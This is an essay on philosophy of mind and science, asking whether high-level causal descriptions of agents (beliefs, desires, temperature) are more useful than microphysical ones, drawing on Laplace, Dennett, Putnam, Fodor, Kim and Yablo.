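# Whether high-level causal descriptions of agents are more useful than microphysical ones

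## The question and the terms it needs

A woman crosses a room, fills a glass at the tap and drinks. We can describe this by saying that she was thirsty, believed the tap would give water, and chose to fetch some. We can also describe it by listing the positions and velocities of the particles in her body and the room, along with the physical laws that govern their motion. That list would be long. Jefferson Lab's *How many atoms are in the human body?* estimates that a 70-kilogram adult contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so including the air, the glass and the water, some 10²⁸ atoms change position as she gets her drink.

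The particle list is a *microphysical description*, or micro-description, which gives the states of a system's smallest parts and the laws they obey. "She wants a drink" belongs to a *high-level description*, or macro-description, whose variables each stand for many possible micro-states. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour one can describe as choosing actions for their expected consequences, so the woman, a dog and a chess program all qualify. Philosophers and scientists disagree about which description is more useful for dealing with agents, and about whether any advantage of the high-level one comes from the world itself or only from the limits of its user.

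The usual reference point on the microphysical side is an imaginary intelligence described by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. This intelligence knows every force in nature and the situation of everything that exists at one instant, and it can do the calculations this knowledge allows. A single formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and "nothing would be uncertain" to it, in the past or the future.

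The passage comes from a book about probability, in which Laplace held that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from human ignorance. If he was right, probabilities (and perhaps all coarse descriptions) are what a mind uses when it lacks data or computing power. He thought the human mind would always stay "infinitely removed" from the vast intelligence, but that astronomy gave a feeble idea of it. One of his examples was Halley's comet. By working out the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, Alexis Clairaut calculated that it would return about the beginning of April 1759, and it came within about a month of that. Clairaut treated each planet as one body with a mass and a position, and didn't need to know anything about Jupiter's atoms. The success that made Laplace's intellect look credible was therefore a success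 of macro-description. This doesn't refute Laplace, whose intellect could do the same calculation atom by atom, but it does mean that a success in mechanics isn't necessarily a success of microphysics.

### A thermostat with three molecules

The remaining terms are easier to define using a system small enough that we can list all its states. Suppose a toy room has three molecules of air, each either slow (S) or fast (F), and a thermostat that runs the heater whenever fewer than two are fast. The room has 2³ = 8 micro-states.

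| Fast molecules | Micro-states | Macro-state | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SSS | cold | on |
| 1 | FSS, SFS, SSF | cold | on |
| 2 | FFS, FSF, SFF | warm | off |
| 3 | FFF | warm | off |

A *coarse-graining* is a many-to-one map from micro-states to macro-states. Here, one such map takes each of the eight micro-states to "cold" or "warm". Counting the fast molecules gives a finer coarse-graining, with four values. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, calls one level of description higher than another when it groups the same possibilities strictly more coarsely. Two levels need not be ranked this way, so biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

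Coarse-grainings are easy to construct. Sorting the eight states by whether the first molecule is slow or fast is a valid many-to-one map. But it is nearly useless to anyone interested in the heater, which is on in three of the four states where the first molecule is slow and in one of the four where it is fast. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, the volume in which List's paper later appeared, similarly complain that any arbitrary choice of details to leave out will produce a level of mere description. A further test is needed to distinguish "cold" from "first molecule slow". Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, proposes that the macro-description should still predict after most of the microscopic detail has been discarded.

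Real temperature passes that test because real rooms hold so many molecules. Temperature is proportional to the average of the molecules' squared speeds, and Rizi puts the relative fluctuation around that average at about 1/√N for N molecules. The fluctuation is 10 percent for a hundred molecules and about one part in 10¹¹ for the 10²² or so in a litre of air, so the air's temperature is sharply defined. For the three molecules in the toy room, the fluctuation is more than half the average, so the toy room has no sharply defined temperature.

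*Supervenience* is the relation in which fixing all the micro-facts fixes all the macro-facts. Applied here, the slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) is that there cannot be a macro-difference without a micro-difference. If one toy room is warm and another is cold, they must differ in at least one molecule, but two cold rooms can also differ in their molecules. The encyclopedia's example is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last microphysical detail. Her copy must share the original's shapes and colours, because those supervene on the canvas, but it does not share the original's price at auction.

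The price depends on facts outside the canvas, and some facts about agents may also depend on things outside the agent. Bennett (2025) points out in *Supervenience* that a hallucination and an accurate perception could involve exactly the same brain activity, in which case being a hallucination does not supervene on the brain alone. A micro-description may therefore have to cover the tap as well as the woman's brain to settle whether she sees a tap or only seems to see one.

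*Multiple realizability* is the possibility that many different micro-states, called realizers, produce one macro-state. "Cold" has four realizers in the toy room. This thin sense is hardly controversial, since nobody expects two thirsty people to match atom for atom. Philosophers of mind usually mean something more demanding. In *Multiple Realizability*, Polger (2024) requires the realizers to be *relevantly* different, as when humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using structures called mushroom bodies. How often this happens is an open empirical question. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent, which looked like vision with a new realizer. Sceptics replied that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual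 cortex, so this may have been the old mechanism in a new place. The case for coarse-graining doesn't depend on the answer, because a many-to-one map requires only the thin sense.

List argues that supervenience does not guarantee that talk of wants and beliefs can be translated into talk of particles. Suppose there are infinitely many possible micro-worlds. Then there are uncountably many *sets* of micro-worlds, but a language like English or formal logic has only countably many sentences. So for almost every set, no sentence of physics picks out exactly that set, and the worlds in which the woman wants a drink might form one of these sets. The mathematics is correct, but it gives a rather weak presumption against translation, because the concepts people use are not a random draw from all possible sets. For example, "cold" in the toy room translates easily as "fewer than two fast molecules".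 Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have found conditions under which translation does follow from supervenience. List answers that the main condition comes close to assuming the bridge laws between levels that a translation would need, and nobody has written those laws down for psychology and physics.

The last term, *intervention*, means setting a variable from outside, cut off from its usual causes, to see what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the underlying idea that a causal relationship is one somebody could in principle exploit for control. Someone who only watched the thermostat would find the heater running in cold rooms and off in warm ones, and might wrongly conclude that heaters cool rooms. Warming the air with a hairdryer and seeing the heater switch off would show that this pattern comes from the temperature's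 effect on the heater.

An intervention on a macro-variable does not determine which realizer will occur. Warming the toy room, for example, can put it in any of four micro-states. Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, counts a coarse variable as a cause only if all its realizers, or nearly all, have the same effect. By this standard, "warm" qualifies as a cause of the heater switching off, but "first molecule slow" does not qualify as a cause of it switching on.

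### Useful for what

A description of an agent can help someone predict, explain or control what the agent does, and it can help the agent itself decide what to do. A description that is good for one of these purposes may be bad for another.

Suppose the woman with the glass has untreated diabetes. Her flatmate can best predict whether she will go to the kitchen in the next hour from the fact that she is thirsty and knows where the tap is. Philosophers call predicting from beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Her doctor, who wants to explain why she has been thirsty for a month, needs to know about the sugar in her blood and the water her kidneys lose in removing it. To control the thirst, the doctor changes her body chemistry with insulin, since no change in her beliefs will lower her blood sugar. But if the flatmate hears that the water supply is contaminated and wants to stop her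 drinking this glass, a shouted warning will work by changing what she believes about the water. The woman herself, deciding whether to drink now or finish her phone call first, needs to know what she could do and what would happen if she did it.

None of these people used a micro-description. Blood sugar is a lower-level variable than thirst, but it is still very coarse, so its advantage for the doctor is no argument for going down to particles. Some explanations do have to go that far. Woodward's example is the specific heat of a gas, the energy needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree. Pressure and temperature explain much of what a gas does, but explaining its specific heat requires quantum mechanics. The right level depends on what is being explained, even for one system and one purpose.

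Explanations at different levels also need not compete. Robertson and Wilson note that lightning and a changing climate can both explain the same bushfire, whereas if lightning started it, a discarded match almost certainly did not. Predictions at different levels, however, can contradict each other. If the flatmate expects the woman to go to the kitchen and a calculation from her particles implies that she will stay where she is, one of the predictions is wrong.

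An agent's own decisions are an unusual case, because deciding presupposes more than one option and a deterministic micro-description allows only one future. List thinks the conflict comes from mixing levels. If the laws of the toy room turn FSS into FFS and SFS into SSS, each micro-state has exactly one successor. But both starting states are "cold", and one becomes warm while the other stays cold, so two outcomes are possible at the level of "cold" and "warm". List argues that, similarly, several actions can be open to a person at the level of agency even if physics allows her particles only one path. A critic can reply that the coarse description omits the fact that determines what she will do. This seems a fair reply if the question is whether her will is free. It has less force if the question is which description helps her choose, because a forecast of her own particles that already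 contains her next action gives her no other action to compare it with.

### What the higher level is supposed to add

Most of the dispute about useful descriptions is among people who accept that the mental supervenes on the physical. It is rarely about whether physics is complete, that is, whether anything besides the micro-facts and their laws affects what happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts supervenience in some form, including dualists who follow Descartes in taking mind and body to be separate things. They disagree about how strong the "cannot" in supervenience is. A dualist may hold that laws of nature tie each mental state to a physical one, but that under different laws a physical duplicate of the woman might have had no experiences at all. There are exceptions to this agreement, such as List, who denies that facts about first-person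 experience supervene on ordinary physical facts.

Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, so granting that it holds leaves open why the pattern exists and what use the higher level is. Bennett observes, for example, that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether somebody called Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because arithmetic can't vary at all and so can't vary without a change of T-shirt. People make three easily confused claims about the use of the higher level.

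The mildest claim is that high-level descriptions are convenient for limited observers. Nobody can solve the equations for 10²³ molecules or, as Woodward adds, make the measurements those equations require. Hardly anyone disputes this claim. It is also compatible with everything Laplace wrote, since an intellect without those limits would not need the convenience.

A stronger claim is that the higher level captures something objective. Once the temperature of a gas is fixed, further differences in how its molecules move make almost no difference to its pressure. Woodward stresses that this would be true of gases even if everybody could track every molecule. Laplace's intellect might never use the word "cold", but it would still find that swapping SSF for FSS leaves the heater running. The relevant limits may also be those of the agent under study rather than the person studying it. Woodward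 credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with this point: if an animal's senses pick up only coarse features of a predator, those features are what cause the animal to run. List goes further, arguing that it would be a kind of miracle if science worked so well level by level and reality had no matching levels. The philosopher John Heil objects that this infers the structure of the world from the structure of our descriptions. The gas example seems to support Woodward's claim without requiring List's, because molecular detail can fail to matter even if there is no further layer of reality above the molecules.

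The most ambitious claim is that the higher level has causal power beyond that of the parts. Some researchers seek support for it in measures of causal strength that can be higher for a macro-description than for the micro-description of the same system, a result they call causal emergence. In the blog post *Downward Causation*, the physicist Sean Carroll distinguishes two things people might mean when they call high-level behaviour truly novel. They might mean that nobody would have guessed it by thinking about the parts, which most reductionists would accept, or that it is independent of what the parts do, which reductionists deny and Carroll finds unclear. One can believe in high-level causes without believing in this independence. Woodward defends causation from higher levels to lower ones, but maintains only that citing the high-level cause is legitimate and loses nothing. He does not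 hold that an explanation from the particles, if anyone could produce one, would be worse. Anyone who claims additional causal power for the higher level has to explain what "cold" does to the heater that the three molecules do not.

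## Thought experiments about a perfect physical predictor

Laplace's intellect lets us test whether high-level descriptions are more than a convenience for limited minds. It can predict every particle without them, so if it would still be missing something, part of their value doesn't come from our limits. Several philosophers have argued over such a predictor, and the argument starts from the more modest problem of how to beat a chess computer.

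### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies for predicting the computer's next move, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, following the electricity through the circuits until type strikes the paper. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be a "pointless and herculean labor". From the *design stance*, the player ignores what the machine is made of and follows its program, assuming that every part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, the player treats the machine as rational and expects the best move given its goals (winning pieces and giving checkmate), its constraints (the rules) and its information (the position on the board).

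Predictions based on a chess computer's program go wrong if the machine breaks down, and so do predictions that assume the computer will play rationally, which also go wrong if the program plays badly. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, and sometimes it is the easiest to use. Someone who sees flood water in the computer's cabinet can predict, without knowing any chess, that it won't make a move.

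When a system is working properly, the intentional stance saves a great deal of work in predicting it. By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them as intelligent people. The resulting predictions are rough, though. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the intentional stance usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three candidates in a position with thirty.

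In the 1971 paper, the choice of stance is purely practical. A chess computer's opponent uses the intentional stance, its redesigner uses the design stance, and its repairer uses the physical stance. One person can switch between them without contradiction. Dennett didn't claim in that paper that the computer *really* has beliefs, and a player who prefers to talk about its "information store" will make the same predictions.

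### Martians on Wall Street

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*. He held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. But how well a strategy works compared with the alternatives depends on who is using it. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a similar objection, and Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's account of it and his reply.

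Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can follow Wall Street particle by particle, and they know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to think of anybody as believing or wanting anything. In that case, we seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limits like ours.

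Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something perfectly objective. Suppose they predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The market would have carried on in the same way if he had used a different finger or tone of voice, or if a different broker had made the call. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who doesn't understand an engine because he doesn't realise that various kinds of spark plug would fit the same socket and run it equally well. Similarly, what happens next sometimes depends on what somebody believes or wants, and not on any of the other ways in which people differ.

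He then imagined a contest. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and a Martian and an Earthling hear her ask whether her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then ask him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a great many things, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the Earthling knew that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

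This is a good answer to a Martian that calculates only what will actually happen, but if it can compute one history, it can compute others. The Martian could move the broker's fingers slightly, run the physics forward, and repeat this for every possible way of placing the order. It would then know at least as well as any broker which changes would have made no difference. It could also vary the traffic on the road to Mrs Gardner's house and find that the car nearly always arrives, so the Earthling's guess would no longer seem magical.

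However, every change in the broker's voice moves the air differently, so at the level of particles every variation makes some difference to what follows. The variations make no difference only when the outcome is described coarsely, for example by how many shares change hands and at what price, or by whether the heater runs in the toy room. The Martian therefore has to ask about the market, which is already a high-level variable, before its calculations can show that the choice of finger doesn't matter.

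A Martian who cares only about where the particles go can predict this just as well without the higher level. If it wants to know what the market depends on, it can work this out from physics, but it will end up sorting micro-states into groups that match "orders 500 shares", whatever it calls them. This supports Dennett's claim that the pattern is objective, but not his further claim that the pattern can be described only from the intentional stance, since the Martian found it by brute force without assuming that anyone was rational.

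The Earthling's weakness is that he hasn't calculated any alternatives and trusts the pattern because it has held before. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post on a forum for AI safety research, adopts Dennett's view and concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. There are only facts about how well the intentional stance models the system for a given observer. In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that arguments about the dangers of AI concern behaviour in new situations, and that success in familiar situations doesn't explain why the predictions should keep working in new ones. He thought an explanation would require something more, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism. jbkjr agreed that extra assumptions about the inner workings are necessary. So using the intentional stance to predict behaviour in new situations also requires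 lower-level facts, though more about the system's design and training than about its particles.

### A square peg and a round hole

Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete physical prediction can be a bad explanation. In his example, from *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), a rigid cubical peg goes through a square hole in a board but not through a round one. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) gives the peg's edges as 15/16 of an inch, the square hole's sides as one inch, and the round hole's diameter as one inch.

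The explanation is geometric. The peg is slightly narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is more than the round hole's diameter. The same reasoning applies to any rigid square peg with sides between about 0.71 inches and one inch, whether it is made of wood, steel or ice.

Putnam accepted that someone could in principle deduce the same result from the particles in the peg and the board. He denied that this deduction would explain the result, or said that it would at best be a "terrible" explanation, because it would obscure the shapes with irrelevant detail. He wanted to draw a similar conclusion about people. He said people worry that "we may be debunked", with something mechanical turning out to be the real explanation of what we do. He argued that this can't happen, whether we are made of matter or soul-stuff.

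In *Putnam on reductionism*, an early reply, Lugg suggests that one could count any deduction from physics as an explanation, and that Putnam has shown only that some explanations are more *revealing* than others. He adds that a reductionist needs only the deduction. Sober developed a similar objection. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fails to fit because it is green, since the colour has no causal role. The particle account makes no such mistake. It gives more detail than most people want, but it still explains why the peg doesn't fit, and Sober considers the preference for less detail a matter of taste.

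Sober's best example is smoking. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, and that equal numbers of smokers inhale each. One gives cancer to 30 percent of the smokers who inhale it, and the other to 10 percent. The risk from "smoking" is the average, 20 percent, which isn't the right figure for any smoker. A finer description that specifies the carcinogen improves the prediction and may also help doctors choose a treatment.

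The peg is different, because once its shape and rigidity are fixed, nothing about its molecules affects whether it fits. The choice of explanation seems less a matter of taste here than Sober allows. People can choose whether to ask what the result depends on, but if they do, they can answer from the dimensions and not from a list of particle positions, at least until somebody works out which changes in the list would matter. Philosophers of causation use the term *proportionality* for the demand for enough detail and no more.

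Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that Putnam's argument doesn't need different kinds of peg. A square has one relevant dimension, the length of its side, while a microphysical description adds others, such as the kinds of particles, the bonds between them and the angles of those bonds. Haug thinks the geometrical explanation would be better for leaving these out even if only one way of building a peg were physically possible. He points out that we can discover and confirm the rule about pegs without knowing anything about their microstructure. But people also discovered that smoking causes cancer without knowing which ingredients were responsible, and the ingredients matter. To show that a detail is irrelevant, we need some reason to think that varying it wouldn't change the result.

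According to Robertson and Wilson, the orthodox view among philosophers of explanation is that the best explanations need not be fundamental. The peg example is good evidence for this view when the omitted details make no difference. Whether beliefs and desires are more like the peg's shape or more like "smoking" is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between beliefs.

### How short a description has to be

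Whether the Martians can miss a real pattern depends on what makes a pattern real, a question Dennett explored with pictures of 900 dots. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, so that the picture shows five black squares, a pattern he called "bar code". The program also adds noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour.

One way to send such a picture is to give the colour of every dot in order. This description, called the *bit map*, takes 900 bits and works for any picture. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He borrowed from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

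The obvious way to describe a noisy bar code is "bar code, except for the following dots". Dennett didn't count the bits this takes, so the figures here are our own. Giving the position of one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, a list of the nine exceptions takes 90 bits. At 25 percent noise there are 225 exceptions, and the list takes 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits of the bit map. A cleverer method is to number every possible set of 225 dots and send the number of the right set. There are about 2⁷²⁵ such sets, so this takes about 725 bits.

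| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list each position | Bits to number the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | about 70 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | about 725 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | about 895 |

Describing the bar code and saying how many dots are wrong might add a few dozen bits. At 25 percent noise the total is still well below 900. At 50 percent it is above 900, and mentioning the bar code adds bits without saving any. One of Dennett's frames is so noisy that nobody can see the squares in it. By his test, the bar code isn't a real pattern in that frame, even though the frame came from the same program as the others.

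A short name, such as "F", could stand for the picture, but a general system needs a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures of 900 dots. Most of those names would be about as long as the bit map.

People often don't need an exact copy. If "bar code with 25 percent noise" is enough, a few words can describe a frame, and two frames with different wrong dots count as the same. This is called coarse-graining, and "she wants a drink" is a similarly coarse-grained description.

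Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to agents. It has a grid of cells, each on or off, and one law. At every tick, a cell with exactly two "on" cells among its eight neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone, even a child, can apply this law by hand without error and so act as a Laplacean predictor of a small enough grid.

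A *glider* is a group of five "on" cells that recovers its shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can say at once that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells down and 100 across. Calculating this cell by cell means checking a block of about 25 cells 400 times, which is 10,000 applications of the law. The glider moves even though cells only turn on and off in place, so it is a different kind of thing from a cell, one that persists while the cells that make it up change. The shortcut can fail, because stray debris can destroy a glider and a configuration called an *eater* can consume one in four ticks.

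Gliders and eaters can serve as parts for a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and up close the pattern would look like a meaningless flicker. Someone who guessed that it was a chess-playing computer could predict its next output by looking for a good chess move, instead of tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

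The chess-player description saves computation, whereas the compression test measures the length of a description. The entire history of a Life grid follows from its first state and a single law, and there may well be no shorter exact description of that history. If so, a predictor with unlimited time who wanted the whole history would do best with the micro-description. Gliders still pass Dennett's test, which requires only something more efficient than the bit map, but that doesn't show that an unlimited predictor needs them. The chess-player description has an advantage because real predictors have limited time.

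### Patterns and their observers

Compression makes patterns objective in one respect, because whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who is looking. Dennett pointed out that if someone rewrote a noisy frame as a string of digits in base 16, we would no longer see the squares, but the pattern would still be there. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss.

Observers differ in what they are willing to treat as noise. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses plain bar code and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and he uses a much more complicated pattern to cut his error rate to 5 percent. Brown wins a larger share of his bets, but Jones can place more because his calculations are so easy, and both get rich. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost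 and how much effort calculation takes. A Martian calculates without effort, so it would always choose Brown's pattern over Jones's, and an even more detailed one over Brown's, until no errors remained.

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that this plurality is worse than Dennett realised. One can subtract any pattern from any set of data and call the remainder noise. As there are infinitely many ways to do this, the data contain infinitely many patterns, and McAllister argues that no available test separates the real ones from the spurious, so if any are real, all of them are. One of his examples from science is the height of the sea surface. It fits a squashed sphere, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the earth's rotation. It also fits a pattern of broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, with the sea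 around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and currents produce finer patterns.

The compression test excludes many proposed patterns. If someone described a bar-code frame as a checkerboard with noise, about half the dots would be exceptions, and listing them would take as many bits as the bit map unless the description of the exceptions used the bar-code pattern itself. The patterns in the sea surface do pass the test, and they don't conflict, since each has a different cause and an oceanographer can accept them all. So there is more than one real pattern, as Dennett already believed, but it doesn't follow that every proposed pattern is real.

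A more serious gap concerns interpretation. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks that compressibility alone is not enough to evaluate a pattern. In the Game of Life, predicting the giant machine as a chess player requires a scheme that matches streams of gliders to moves. With a contrived enough scheme, one could read chess moves into almost any flickering grid, because the scheme itself would supply the moves. It seems reasonable to count the scheme's length as part of the description, much as Dennett counted the full length of a system of names. Describing people by their beliefs is probably still efficient by this measure, because the same short set of rules about what people see, know and want applies to billions of people.

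### When two sets of beliefs fit one person

The gamblers' problem becomes harder when the pattern is somebody's mind. Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones each have an account of Ella's beliefs and desires. The accounts mostly agree and have predicted her behavior equally well, but they fail on different occasions. Brown wrongly predicts that she will order the steak, and Jones is wrong about something else. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

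Dennett argued that even if Ella does kill herself, this would not show that Brown knew what she really believed and wanted. Jones can put his failed prediction down to noise, as Brown did with the steak, and there may be no deeper fact that makes either account the true one. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett contrasted his own view with this, since Brown and Jones make conflicting predictions and thermometers with different scales never do.

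This doesn't make all interpretations equally good. Some require such far-fetched excuses (for example, that she didn't believe the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates) that they are self-defeating. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave another reason not to worry in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought that belief has meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition that works in every conceivable state of the world destroys a good concept.

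The two accounts are not equally useful to someone responsible for Ella's safety, even if their overall records are equally good. Missing a real danger is far worse than worrying for nothing, so Brown's warning is worth acting on whether or not his account is the "true" one. Dennett also conceded that someone who looked more closely at the physical details might have predicted what Ella would do. In this case the intentional stance leaves out something that matters, and a Martian who predicts from those details would be more useful.

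The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have said that there is a fact about Ella's beliefs, because he held that beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. On this view, a clean process produces the pattern and other causes add noise, as in the program that printed the bar code. If he was right, a good enough brain scan could show whether Brown or Jones was correct. The hypothesis is respectable, since many patterns in science have this sort of explanation.

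Dennett offered a second set of pictures as an alternative. He began with five blurry clusters of dots, then repeatedly chose a group of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges, which the original clusters lacked. He suggested that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way, because people have to put vague states of mind into definite words. In *True Believers*, for example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett claimed only that Fodor's view went beyond the evidence, not that he had refuted it.

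Richard Rorty took the opposite view from Fodor's, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. As Dennett presents him, he might say that we create our success in predicting each other by agreeing to play the same game. This is partly true, since Mrs Gardner's caller will come home within the hour partly because he has said so. But it can't fully explain our success, because the intentional stance also works on creatures that have agreed to nothing. Dennett's example was a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and almost everyone would bet on the mouse choosing the cheese. He also observed that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

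Paul Churchland accepted that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour extremely well, but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would give up the old one, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett called this a hunch and offered to discuss odds. He was surely right that a description of every neuron would predict more and that almost nobody could use it. However, Churchland's replacement needn't be that detailed. It could be a set of coarse variables describing brain activity, which might do for some of our beliefs what blood sugar did for the diabetic woman's thirst. Another high-level description would then replace talk of those beliefs.

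## Whether the cause lies at the higher or the lower level

A description can predict an agent's behaviour without naming what causes it. Thirst might best predict whether the woman will walk to the tap, even if something else moves her legs. Anyone who wants to control an agent, or to explain what it did, needs to know whether its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour or only accompany the brain activity that causes it.

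### Laws that physics has no words for

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that the laws of economics, psychology and the other "special sciences" need not reduce to physics. Suppose economists have a law that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. Reducing this law, in Fodor's sense, requires a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂ and two *bridge laws*, one matching S₁ with P₁ and the other S₂ with P₂.

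Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a huge list of alternatives joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every exchange that *could* happen. Fodor thought it very unlikely that physics has a law about the things on that list as such, just as no science has a law about things moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower.

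Fodor accepted what he called token physicalism, the view that every particular event in any science is a physical event. He denied only that the categories of the other sciences match those of physics. He expected psychology's categories not to match because of multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same psychological state. He thought these systems probably included machines without neurons. He admitted that his reasons were not conclusive, because the categories could turn out to match after all.

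Fodor's argument against translation is better than List's counting of infinite sets, because it starts from a category that people use. An economist who gave up the word "money" would have no practical way to state Gresham's law. But whenever somebody spends a bad coin, physics still accounts for the movement of the hand. Fodor's argument leaves open whether the exchange itself causes anything, or only the particles that make it up on that occasion.

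### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a higher-level property can't be a cause if it is something over and above its physical basis. He was arguing against *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that mental properties supervene on physical ones but aren't identical to them. His argument, applied to the woman reaching for her glass, has three premises.

1. Her intention supervenes on the state of her brain, but is not the same thing as that state.
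2. Her reaching has a sufficient physical cause, as every physical effect does if it has a cause at all. The brain state on which her intention supervenes is that cause.
3. If one state suffices for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes the effect as well. This is the *exclusion principle*.

It follows that her intention does not cause her to reach. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) recounts that Kim thought there are mental causes and so concluded that nonreductive physicalism must be false. One way to keep mental causes is to identify each intention with its neural realizer.

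Multiple realizability supports the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a "no-gap" argument for the second, which is that physicists have identified the causes of a great many physical events and have never needed to cite a distinctively mental one. A few philosophers would still reject this premise rather than abandon everyday explanations that cite beliefs. That seems a lot to give up while the exclusion principle is open to doubt.

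Much of the exclusion principle's appeal comes from cases where the two causes are independent. If a soul and a brain each independently produced every action, they would have to produce the same movement every time, like two assassins whose bullets always arrive together. One philosopher calls this an "intolerable coincidence". An intention and its realizer involve no such coincidence, because they are not independent. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, point out that we can ask whether a prisoner would have died if one member of the firing squad had not fired, but we can't ask what the brain state would have done without the intention, because it can't occur without it. Kim's worry remains that the brain state already produces the action, so the intention contributes nothing. Whether he is right depends on what causes do.

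### How much detail a cause should have

Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply to Kim uses the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet suffices for the pecking, and its being red supervenes on its being scarlet, so by the exclusion principle its redness is not a cause. This seems backwards, since saying that she pecked because the target was scarlet suggests that she would have ignored a crimson one.

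Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. Suppose Sophie, a pigeon who pecks at anything red, pecks at a scarlet target. In Yablo's terms, red *screens off* scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet. "Coloured" would be too general, since she ignores blue. Sometimes the more specific cause is the proportional one. If another pigeon pecks only at scarlet, scarlet is the proportional cause of her pecking and red is too general.

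List and Menzies turned this idea into a test. F makes a difference to G if two counterfactuals are true:

- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and cures people at 150 or more. A patient takes 150 and recovers. Describing the cause as "at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions. "More than 50" fails the first because 100 wouldn't have cured her, and "exactly 150" fails the second because 200 would have.

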